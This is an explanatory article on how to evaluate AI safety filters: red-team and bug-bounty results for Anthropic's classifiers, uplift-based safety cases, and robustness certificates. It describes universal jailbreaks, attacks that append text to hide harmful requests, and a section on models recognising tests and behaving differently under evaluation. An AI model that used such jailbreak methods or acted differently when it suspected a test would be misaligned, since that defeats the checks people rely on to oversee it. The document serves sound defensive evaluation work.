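The pharmacy filter's 1% miss rate applies to customers who ask a question once, not to someone who rewords a refused question and tries again. If each rewording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a person who tried 100 of them would succeed 63% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because the filter may treat every version of a question alike, or much higher, because people learn from each refusal.

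An attacker who keeps trying needs to find only one input that the filter misses, and any filter with a miss rate above zero has such inputs. Attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten many defences that had passed fixed tests, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as typical. For these attackers, a safety case has to rely on a claim about how hard the filter is to defeat. The evidence for that claim comes mainly from red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the filter fail.

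### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed red-team results for its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes sample requests and replies for each entry, and the developers add translated and rephrased versions. They then train two classifiers on this data, one that scores the request and one that scores the reply after every token, so the system can cut off an answer partway.

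Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards on the great majority of questions in a subject. They focused on these because building a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable, detailed help with most of them.

Outsiders tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which paid them for finding faults. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 a report. About 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). A language model graded their results against the answers of a model with no safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained all ten answers with at least half the unguarded model's detail, though nine contained more than six. No report contained more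 than five answers with full detail.

The paper's figures for refusals and running costs come from a later version, which the team tested only with automatically generated attacks.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Content it blocks | Four kinds of weapon | Chemical weapons |
| Test | Bug bounty, about 4,720 hours | 5,681 attacks of kinds left out of its training |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions | Attack success fell from 86% to under 5% |
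| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter |
| Added computing cost | High | 23.7% |

A vendor who quoted the 4,720 hours alongside the 0.38% would be combining figures from two different filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post announcing the work, reports them separately. A filter that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic can be far stricter than one a company could sell. Anthropic still makes a milder version of this trade in the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model. It widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of mostly harmless requests that the filters block to be surer of catching the harmful ones.

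Sharma and colleagues also tested several set-ups on a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input filter added and 0.5% with both filters. The filters accounted for most of the reduction on these prompts. But 0.5% is the success rate per prompt, not per attacker, and one attacker can send thousands of prompts.

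One report seemed at first to be a complete success for the attacker. The team traced it to a coding error that let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged the reply. The filter had flagged the reply correctly, but the error made the integrity claim (that the system acts on the filter's verdict) false.

The first-generation filter's record of no universal jailbreaks did not last. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight levels, and The Decoder reported within a week that one participant had passed them all. By then participants had spent an estimated 3,700 hours and sent about 300,000 messages, but no single method had worked on every level. Anthropic later wrote in its summary of the 2026 system that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation. Sharma and colleagues report none, so the later count may include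 the public challenge. A safety case that claims nobody has broken a filter should therefore state the date of that claim.

### The 2026 successor

After further testing exposed weaknesses in the paired filters, Cunningham and colleagues built a filter that scores the reply together with the request. Their final system first checks every exchange with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers the guarded model computes while it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system acts on a weighted average of the two scores. Averaging helps because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

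Red teamers attacked four versions, this time with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five answers that each have at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Share of traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
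| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and reply scored together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version, a large saving that is easy to verify. The fall in refusals depends on the baseline: it is 87% relative to the 0.38% rate in the 2025 paper, but about a third relative to the older design in this table.

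The improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the final system were no better than the version before it, red teamers would still have had almost a 50% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were no better than the first version, the chance would have been about 12%. The questions and bounty payments also changed between rounds. The results are consistent with a real improvement, and the design gives reasons to expect one, but a safety case shouldn't treat 5.1 and 18.7 as precise measurements.

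### Total hours and the cost of one attack

Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the person who found the one high-risk vulnerability took 30. The 30 hours is the best available evidence of how long a successful attack takes. The total includes the time of everyone who failed, so it shows that success was rare among these testers, not how long an attacker needs. A defensible claim would be: "In 1,736 hours of paid testing, the quickest high-risk attack took 30 hours, and no attack answered all eight questions."

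The same caution applies to the 2025 prototype. By the rule of three, 4,720 hours without a success would mean a discovery rate of at most about one per 1,600 hours, at 95% confidence. But that calculation assumes every hour is equally productive, regardless of who is working. The active participants averaged about 26 hours each, so their results are weak evidence of what a skilled person could do in two months. They could also collect their money once an answer was half as detailed as the unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for anything better.

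The cost of finding an attack can differ hugely from the cost of using it. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks treats these separately. It scores each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to use once someone knows it
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

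A technique scores zero for the last of these if it takes months of specialist work to find and a trusted tester keeps it confidential. Once somebody publishes it, the technique gets the full score, although neither it nor the filter has changed. A severity score can also fall, because Anthropic measures the gain in capability against the tools available at the time. The pharmacy's claim about the effort an attack takes should therefore give separate figures for finding an attack and for copying one, and the chain should revise both when someone publishes a method.

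### A safety case based on effort

A developer that knows an attack takes 30 hours still has to work out whether its system is acceptably safe. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues published in May 2025, sets out one way to estimate risk from the effort an attack takes. Its hypothetical developer has an assistant that, without safeguards, could help people cause large-scale harm. The attackers are novices, meaning individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The developer wants to show that the assistant adds less expected harm than some threshold, measured for example in deaths or financial damage per year.

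Experts first write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the route to harm, in the proportions that a real attacker would need. They don't show the set to the people building the safeguards. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute milder ones, but has to justify the substitution.

A red team then tries to get the requests answered. It includes contractors hired for their skill, who are paid a wage plus a bonus for success, and members of the public, who are paid only for results. None of them should own shares in the developer. They can attempt the requests in any order and use whatever a novice could, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful it is compared with the unguarded model's answer.

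Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. One tester might get two answers in the first 10 hours and eight in the first 50. The developer combines these curves and extends them to cover longer attempts.

A tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for weaknesses, so the developer only tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their scores. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

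### Turning effort into risk

The uplift model converts the curves into expected harm. For any version of the assistant, including none at all, the yearly risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

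Safeguards enter the model as delay. If an attacker would make *Q* useful requests a day to an unguarded assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Getting round the safeguards for those requests adds *E*(*r*) days, which the developer reads off the red team's curves. The attacker then has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later:

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

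Suppose the pharmacy chain is worried about organised prescription fraud, which takes weeks of work and many questions. In this invented example, it expects 40 attempts a year, each costing £100,000 if it succeeds. A fraudster would make one useful request a day to an unguarded assistant, and red teaming suggests that the safeguards add a day to each request. After 40 days, someone using the guarded assistant has made only 20 days' progress.

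| Days the fraudster spends | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 40 | 30% | 3% | 15% | 5% |
| 60 | 10% | 6% | 30% | 9% |
| Weighted average | | 2.1% | 10.5% | 3.6% |

With no assistant, fraud costs the chain 40 × 2.1% × £100,000, or £84,000 a year. With the unguarded assistant it costs £420,000, and with the guarded one £144,000. The safeguards cut the uplift from £336,000 to £60,000. If the chain tolerates an uplift of £100,000, it can deploy the guarded assistant.

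That conclusion is sensitive to the red team's estimate. If real fraudsters need only half a day to get each request past the safeguards, their average chance of success rises to about 5.6% and the uplift rises to £140,000, which is over the limit. The conclusion also depends on the model's fixed number of attempts. If the assistant's reputation attracted 40 more fraudsters a year, the yearly cost would be £288,000 and the uplift £204,000, even with the original one-day delay.

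Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that developers can make them all conservative. The chances of success are probably the hardest parameters to estimate, because they depend on what people manage to do with an answer. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should directly measure how much an AI system increases people's ability to cause harm. For the pharmacy, that could mean giving volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty, with and without the assistant.

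### One month to respond

A filter that withstood red teaming before launch may fail later, once many more people are trying to get around it. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps the red team working after launch. If the model predicts that risk will pass the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

To check whether a month is enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards stop working altogether. Risk rises gradually because attackers still need time to finish what they are doing, and with the example settings it takes three months to pass the threshold. Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month period as arbitrary, and say that this kind of safety case is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests.

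The pharmacy's main hazard is of that kind, since a poisoner may need only one answer. If a published method disabled the filter for everyone, the assistant would give at least ten harmful answers a day, or about 300 in a month, while the chain tolerates one a week. Responding to the method within a month might be fast enough for prescription fraud, but for poisoning the chain would need to respond within hours.

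### The tree of claims

The example case assembles these pieces into a tree. In shortened form, it runs:

- The assistant does not add more than the threshold level of risk.
  - It could do so only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
  - With the safeguards and response policies in place, risk along that route stays below the threshold.
    - The developer corrects a dangerous trend within a month.
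    - The evaluations do not understate the risk a month ahead.
      - The test requests represent what attackers would ask.
      - The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones.
      - The testers are more competent on average than novice attackers, and as well equipped and motivated.
      - The model behaves under test as it does in use.
      - The estimates for bans, uplift and sudden collapse are conservative.
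    - The current estimate for a month ahead is below the threshold.
  - The developer keeps the safeguards in place and effective.

The tree shows where the support is thin. The only evidence listed for the claim about representative requests is "Expert assessment", which is also the evidence listed for the uplift model's assumptions, its parameters and the simulation. This is understandable in a sketch for an imaginary developer, but a real case would have to name the experts, record their reasoning and show how far they disagreed.

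### Whether the testers match the attackers

Skilled, well-paid testers are plausibly better than the average novice, but the average matters less than the best attacker who shares a method. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody in their bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version in the table above. Expert red teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a safety case based only on the bounty would have missed them.

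The example case partly deals with this by letting testers search for and buy other people's jailbreaks, but that covers only methods that someone has published or offered for sale. This approach may also underestimate what novices can do with public material. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

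Hours are also an unstable measure of effort, because a tester with an automated tool can try more in an hour than someone typing by hand can in a week, and the tools keep improving. A claim about how much effort an attack takes should specify the tools the testers used, and the developer should repeat the test when better ones become available.

### Whether the requests are representative

In the 2025 bounty, four reports got past the filter on the hardest of the ten questions, and more than 30 did on the easiest. A different ten questions could have made the same filter look much stronger or weaker. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that attackers would need answered, but doing so requires knowing the route to harm. When there are many routes, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that should be especially easy to get past the safeguards. If testers fail at those,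 they would probably fail at the rest.

Success across a whole set of questions is also a poor measure for harms that need only one answer. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to argue that partial success gives an attacker little. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting the detailed answer needed for each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Their version is more favorable to attackers because it also counts partial answers, and they offer it only as an illustration. The pharmacy's poisoner needs only one step, so the chance stays at 60%. The chain should report the time to the first harmful answer on each hazard, regardless of whether anyone got all the answers.

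The grading is also uncertain, and may make the filter look weaker than it is. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the most successful reports exploited the way the grader awarded points, and that the answers were less useful than their scores implied. But an answer with a low score could also contain the one fact an attacker needed.

### Behaviour under test and in use

The example case depends on the guarded model behaving the same way for a red team as for customers. A model that recognised a test might refuse more often than usual, which would make the safeguards as a whole look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues considered this unlikely in 2025, partly because models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing.

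That premise is now harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several properties that let people monitor AI systems appear to be weakening. Anthropic's audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model bears more directly on the premise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that an automated judge concluded in 43% of the audit's transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema adds that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much such awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

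The problem affects refusal training more directly than it affects a separate filter, which scores whatever text it receives. But it can still affect tests of the filter. When an output filter is tested together with the guarded model, it receives only that model's replies, so if the model refuses during the test, the filter has nothing harmful to catch. A probe that reads the model's internal numbers could also be affected if those numbers differ when the model suspects a test. One remedy is to test the filter on its own, using harmful replies from a model without refusal training.

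### The UK principles for evaluating safeguards

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, helped write the example case, which builds on the institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* from February 2025. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. The right-hand column applies them to the invented pharmacy.

| Step | What the developer does | Pharmacy example |
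|---|---|---|
| 1. State the requirements | Says what the safeguards must prevent, for which attackers and under what assumptions | No help with poisoning another person, for customers with no special skill |
| 2. Plan the safeguards | Lists those that block harmful behaviour, those that control access and those that keep the others effective | The filter and refusal training, customer accounts, and a process for updating the filter |
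| 3. Document the evidence | Gathers test and red-team results, with outsiders producing or reviewing them | Pharmacists' test requests and an outside red team |
| 4. Plan regular reassessment | Tests again as new attacks and better methods appear | New red teaming each quarter and after every filter update |
| 5. Decide whether this is enough | Combines the evidence and the plan into a justification, and invites criticism | A safety case that an outside reviewer can challenge |

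The principles don't specify how much robustness is enough. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the example case, presents the uplift model as one way to set that level, by linking a measurement of the safeguards to a tolerable amount of risk. A developer could follow all five steps without the model, but would then need another reason to accept, say, 30 hours and reject ten.

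GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on each major deployment separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. A pharmacy chain therefore can't use its vendor's red-team results unless its own accounts, settings and filter version match the ones tested. It could hire five testers for a week each, 200 hours in total, and might learn that the quickest got an answer about poisoning in three hours. The chain could include that figure in its safety case, but three hours would hardly deter someone who has spent weeks planning to kill a relative. The case would have to rely on other layers of protection against that person.

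## What mathematical proofs about a filter cover

A red team can try only a finite number of requests, so the filter may still miss one the team didn't try. A proof shows that a property holds for every input in a specified region, but for text, a region small enough to prove something about that still contains the requests that matter is hard to find.

A check is sound if it never passes a region that contains an exception, and complete if it passes every region that has none. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines a robustness certificate as a check that is sound but not complete. A pass therefore proves that the classifier has no exception in the region, while a failure may only mean that the method was too weak to prove it.

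### Why text is a hard case

A useful region is fairly easy to define for images. An engineer can take a photograph and consider every version in which no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. These all look the same to a person, so the classifier should give them the same label.

Text has no agreed measure of distance under which small changes reliably preserve the correct label. A region of texts that differ by a few words includes some with a different correct label, because changing one word can reverse it. The region also excludes most ways to ask the same question, such as a Polish translation, which changes every word.

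Checking every possible text is also infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token requests.

The alternative is to reason about the network's arithmetic, but modern filters are too large for the existing methods. Exact solvers treat the network as a logic problem and search for a counterexample. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes them as computationally intractable for deep transformers, the type of network behind language models. Faster methods calculate upper and lower bounds on each layer's outputs, but the errors build up from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to be useful. Developers can also train a network so that its output changes only slowly with its input. According to *From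 Transformers to Weighted Automata*, this weakens the attention mechanism that makes transformers effective, and still gives very small guarantees.

### A proof about the last layer

Kezins and colleagues avoid both problems by leaving most of the network out of the proof. A filter of the kind they study turns a text into a list of numbers, *x*, and its final layer turns that list into a score:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*, and score = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

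The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. The researchers run known harmful texts through the network, record the list of numbers for each, and draw a box around the resulting points, with a lower limit *l*ᵢ and an upper limit *u*ᵢ in each dimension. They then ask whether every point in the box scores above the threshold.

One calculation answers this. The score always rises with *z*, so the lowest score in the box is at the lowest *z*. Each dimension contributes its own term to *z*, and within a box each can take its worst value regardless of the others. A positive weight contributes least at the lower limit and a negative weight at the upper limit, which gives

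*z*_min = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*

In a two-dimensional example, *w* = (2, −1), *b* = 0.5 and the box runs from (0.2, 0.1) to (1, 0.8). The score is lowest at the corner (0.2, 0.8), where *z*_min = 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.1 and the score is about 0.525. The box passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.6. For the box itself, the check is sound and complete, since a failure always identifies a point that scores too low.

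That point need not correspond to any text. Suppose the box was drawn around two harmful requests, at (0.2, 0.1) and (1, 0.8). They score 0.69 and 0.85, so the filter catches both at a threshold of 0.6. The box fails only because of a corner where there may be no request. To reduce this empty space, Kezins and colleagues rotate the axes to fit the data more tightly, which leaves the scores unchanged, and draw separate boxes around clusters of points. They cannot convert a failing point back into text.

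### What the three classifiers showed

The team trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the boxes from 10,000 toxic examples. For all three classifiers, every configuration of boxes contained a counterexample at both thresholds the team tried. One threshold balanced misses against false alarms, and the other was low enough to catch all 100 toxic examples in a separate test set.

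The team also fitted bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the same points instead of using boxes, and calculated the share of the fitted distribution that scores above the threshold. This share is labeled "coverage" in the table.

| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Cautious threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 | Coverage, balanced | Coverage, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 90% | 98% |
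| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 55% | 100% |

Kezins and colleagues correctly conclude that the classifiers have provable safety holes, but the proof was hardly needed. Each classifier scored at least one of the 10,000 examples far below both thresholds, and a box that contains such an example has to fail. Running the classifiers on the examples would have revealed the same misses. The box method is also sensitive to labelling errors, because one harmless sentence with the wrong label, which the filter rightly scores low, makes the whole box fail.

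The coverage figures are harder to interpret. At the balanced threshold, GPT-2, Llama and BERT caught 85, 100 and 86 of the 100 toxic test examples, which doesn't closely match their calculated coverage of 90%, 80% and 55%, respectively. At the cautious threshold of 0.13, BERT's calculated coverage is 100%, yet a known toxic example scores 0.070 and falls below the threshold. The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but the real points don't follow that distribution closely enough for the result to serve as a detection rate. The cautious threshold also led BERT to flag 59 of 100 harmless test examples and GPT-2 to flag 83.

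Even a box that passed would cover less than it seems to. When the team built a single box for Llama from 9,900 toxic examples, only 23% of the held-out toxic examples fell inside it. A new example must be within the limits in every one of thousands of dimensions, so it can easily land outside even if it shows the same kind of harm. The region excludes other kinds of harm by design, so a box built from toxic remarks supports no claim about poisoning.

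For the pharmacy, the vendor could build a box from 500 poisoning requests written by the pharmacists and prove that everything in it scores above 0.80. The proof would not show whether a customer's new wording lands in the box, because that depends on the rest of the network, which the proof leaves out. The vendor could also make the proof succeed by removing low-scoring requests before building the box. The safety case would therefore need a record of how the vendor chose the requests and a test of how many new hazardous requests fall inside the box.

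### Certificates against added text

Another group of methods defines the region in terms of the text itself. *CluCERT* (2025) gives the usual definition of a certified radius, which is the number of words an attacker can change in a given text without changing the classifier's verdict. The earliest certificates, from around 2019, covered word or character substitutions. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues note in *AdaptDel* (2025) that certificates against synonym and word substitution do not cover inserted or deleted words.

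*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents an early certificate for a safety filter. Its procedure, erase-and-check, addresses attackers who add text to a harmful request to hide it. The simplest version runs the filter on the whole request, then on the request without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of *d* tokens. It blocks the request if the filter flags any of these versions.

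If an attacker adds *d* or fewer tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request, so the procedure must block the longer request whenever the filter blocks the original. This proves, without testing any attacks, that the detection rate on requests with added text is at least the filter's detection rate on the bare requests. Kumar and colleagues measured the rate on bare requests as 92% for a filter based on Llama 2 and 100% for a smaller trained classifier. The 100% came from 120 requests, so by the Clopper–Pearson formula it supports a miss rate of at most about 2.5%. The same uncertainty applies to the guarantee for requests with added text, because that guarantee depends on the measured rate.

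The number of times the filter must run depends on where the attacker can add text. If the attacker can add text only at the end, a limit of 20 added tokens requires 21 runs. If the attacker can add tokens anywhere in the request, the procedure has to try erasing every combination of tokens up to the limit. For a request of 20 tokens and a limit of six, that takes about 60,000 runs.

Each extra run also adds another chance of a false alarm. A parent might write, "How much paracetamol would kill a toddler? I need to know whether to call an ambulance", which looks more harmful without the second sentence. With a limit of 20 tokens at the end, the two filters wrongly blocked about 3% and 2% of harmless requests. At the pharmacy, 3% would mean about 30,000 customers wrongly blocked each day, compared with 5,000 now.

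Some later guarantees rest on assumptions about how attacks behave. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes copies of a request to break any attack text in it. The guarantee assumes that changing at least *k* characters of the attack text disables it with probability at least 1 − *ε*, and developers estimate *ε* from examples. An attack that survives such changes better than the examples did would make the assumption false, so a safety case would have to list the possibility of such an attack as a defeater.

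### Certificates against changed words

Most current certificates for edited text use randomised smoothing. For images, the method adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the classifier's majority verdict. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this kind of noise has no clear meaning for words, so methods for text remove words at random instead.

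Suppose the pharmacy's system makes many copies of a request, deletes each word with a probability of 90%, and finds that the filter would call 80% of all such copies hazardous. If an attacker inserts one word into the request, that word is deleted from 90% of the new copies, which are then like copies of the original. At least 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the new copies must therefore still get a hazardous verdict. After four insertions the guaranteed share is 0.9⁴ × 80%, or about 52%, still a majority. After five it falls to about 47%, so the certificate covers up to four inserted words.

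The method suits long documents better than short questions. In the same example, a 20-word request would have only two words left on average, and the filter would have to recognise a poisoning from those two.

Huang and colleagues adapt the deletion rate to the length of the text, and their certificates cover inserted, deleted and substituted words. On reviews, emails and news articles averaging 134 to 270 words, the mean certified radius ranged from about 1 to 12 words. The system estimates the vote from a sample, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence. Each certificate took 5,000 runs of the classifier, which would mean five billion runs a day for the pharmacy's million daily requests. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a "syntactic surrogate" for preserving meaning.

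*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents a method that certifies a text in a single run, without sampling, but only for convolutional classifiers, an older and simpler type of network. On a news dataset, the verified accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two.

In the newest results, the guarantees shrink quickly as the number of edits grows. Zargarbashi and colleagues used smoothing to certify a classifier that sorts news into four topics. The share of texts they could certify fell from 98.5% with no edits to 77.9% with two edits and 14.6% with five. They also propose a check that takes much less computation, needing only one run to decide whether to certify a text, but its guarantee holds only on average. With their usual setting, an attacker who makes small changes can cause the check to approve a changed verdict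 on at most 5% of inputs.

This kind of average would be nearly worthless for the pharmacy if the team calibrated it on ordinary traffic. Hazardous requests are only 0.01% of that traffic, so the check could be wrong about every one of them and still have an average error rate far below 5%. Calibrating on hazardous requests alone would help, provided the team had a few hundred that resembled the ones customers send.

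### Safety filters in control theory

Control engineers use "safety filter" to mean something different, which can come with a much stronger proof. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, describes its three parts: a monitor that judges each proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and a rule for switching between them.

A car approaching a wall at speed *v* needs *v*²/(2 × 8) metres to stop if it can brake at 8 m/s², or 25 metres from 20 m/s. The safe set contains every combination of speed and distance from the wall that leaves enough room to stop. The filter lets the driver do anything that keeps the car in this set, and brakes otherwise. Since braking is always available and always keeps the car in the set, a car that starts there never hits the wall, whatever the driver does.

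In general, engineers define a margin ℓ(*s*), the distance between a state *s* and failure, and calculate

*V* = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(*s*))

The value *V* of a state is the smallest margin from failure that the system reaches from that state if it does its best to avoid failing. The safe set contains the states where *V* is zero or more. The proof relies on a model of the dynamics, meaning how the state changes after each action, so it covers every possible driver. It no longer applies if the model assumes stronger braking than the road allows. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road needs 40 metres to stop if it can brake at only 5 m/s², which is further than the model predicts.

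Pandya and colleagues train a small language model to play this role for AI agents that act through text. It reads a description of the situation, estimates whether a proposed action will lead to failure later and, if so, suggests another. The learned version keeps two advantages over an ordinary guardrail. Its training defines failure by outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget, and the system can recover instead of just refusing. In their tests, a monitor that had learned to predict only the result of the next action often intervened too late for any fallback to work.

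The learned version loses the proof because a neural network now estimates the safe set. In simulated driving, 77.3% of runs reached the goal and 18.8% failed, compared with a 13.2% failure rate for a filter with direct access to the car's true position. The learned monitor also overestimated the chance of recovery, and detected only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback could not save the car. Training the monitor requires a simulator and a fixed definition of failure.

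The pharmacy has no equations that predict what a customer will do with an answer, and no fallback can undo an answer the customer has already read. The control approach would fit better if the assistant could order medicines, because the quantity dispensed follows simple arithmetic and a conventional rule checker could limit it.

### The sentence that each proof supports

With invented values for the pharmacy, a safety case could state the results as follows.

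| Method | Sentence for the safety case |
|---|---|
| Box around known examples | "Every point in box B scores above 0.80 in the final layer of version 4.2." |
| Fitted distribution | "If the internal representations of hazardous requests follow distribution D, 90% of them score above 0.80." |
| Erase-and-check | "If version 4.2 blocks a request at threshold 0.80, erase-and-check also blocks it with up to 20 tokens added at the end." |
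| Randomised smoothing | "With 95% confidence, inserting up to four words does not change the smoothed filter's verdict on request Q." |
| Cheaper average certificate | "If attackers change up to two words in requests like those in set C, the check approves a changed verdict on at most 5% of them, on average." |
| Control-theoretic filter | "If the model of the dynamics is correct and the system starts in safe set S, it never enters failure set F." |

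Pandya and colleagues' learned guardrail is not in the table because its support is a test result rather than a proof: "In simulated driving, 18.8% of runs with the guardrail failed."

The erase-and-check guarantee would be the most useful to the pharmacy chain because it can be combined with ordinary test results. If tests show that the filter misses at most 1.4% of plainly worded poisoning requests, the same limit applies to those requests with up to 20 tokens added at the end. The chain would have to measure false alarms again. It would also still need red teaming for questions that customers rewrite, because each rewritten question is a new request and the proof applies only if the filter blocks that request without the added tokens.

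## Where claims of determinism mislead

The erase-and-check guarantee assumes that the filter gives a piece of text the same verdict every time. If the filter blocks a request and later passes the identical text, the proof no longer covers versions of that request with words added. Vendors who promise this consistency usually call it determinism, but the word has at least four senses, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

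| Sense | What it would mean for the pharmacy filter | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | The same request always gets the same verdict | Repeated runs, at busy and quiet times |
| Predictable | A pharmacist can tell what the verdict will be without running the filter | Pharmacists' forecasts, compared with the verdicts |
| Rule-based | The verdict follows from written rules | The rules, and the code that applies them |
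| Correct | The filter blocks every hazardous request and no permitted ones | Tests, within the limits on what testing can show |

A product can have some of these properties without the rest. A hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, follows published rules and always gives the same file the same fingerprint, but nobody can predict the fingerprint without computing it. A rule that blocks every message containing the word "dose" is repeatable, predictable and easy to read, but it would turn away many of the pharmacy's innocent customers.

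### Two vendors' claims

Data443's *Deterministic Policy vs LLM-Based Filters for AI Agents* advertises a rule engine for AI agents with the words "No probability. No guessing." It defines a deterministic system as one that always produces the same output from the same input, which is repeatability. As evidence, it describes the engine and gives some sample rules, including one that denies transfers above $10,000 to unapproved destinations. This evidence supports a claim that the decisions follow written rules and makes repeatability plausible. It does not show that the decisions are right, and Data443 acknowledges that a faulty rule would allow or block the wrong things.

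In the same post, Data443 warns that a product with machine learning anywhere in its decision path "is not truly deterministic". That does not follow from its own definition. A trained filter has fixed coefficients, and engineers can make it give identical outputs for identical inputs. The warning uses "deterministic" in a different sense, to mean following written rules, which a trained filter does not have.

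Amazon Web Services sells a policy engine for agents and lists "Deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees" among its benefits, because a gateway outside the agent's code checks every action that goes through it. This supports a rule-based claim and part of an integrity claim. The guarantee is that the gateway enforces whatever policy the customer wrote, even if that policy is mistaken.

### Why the same request can get two scores

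A filter with fixed coefficients can still vary between runs, and sampling is the easiest cause to remove. If a filter gives the word "unsafe" a probability of 70% and picks its word at random according to that probability, it will flag the same request about seven times in ten. The operator can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable word, or by reading the probability directly as a score. Fixing the random seed makes the sampling repeatable, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that it does not address variation in the arithmetic.

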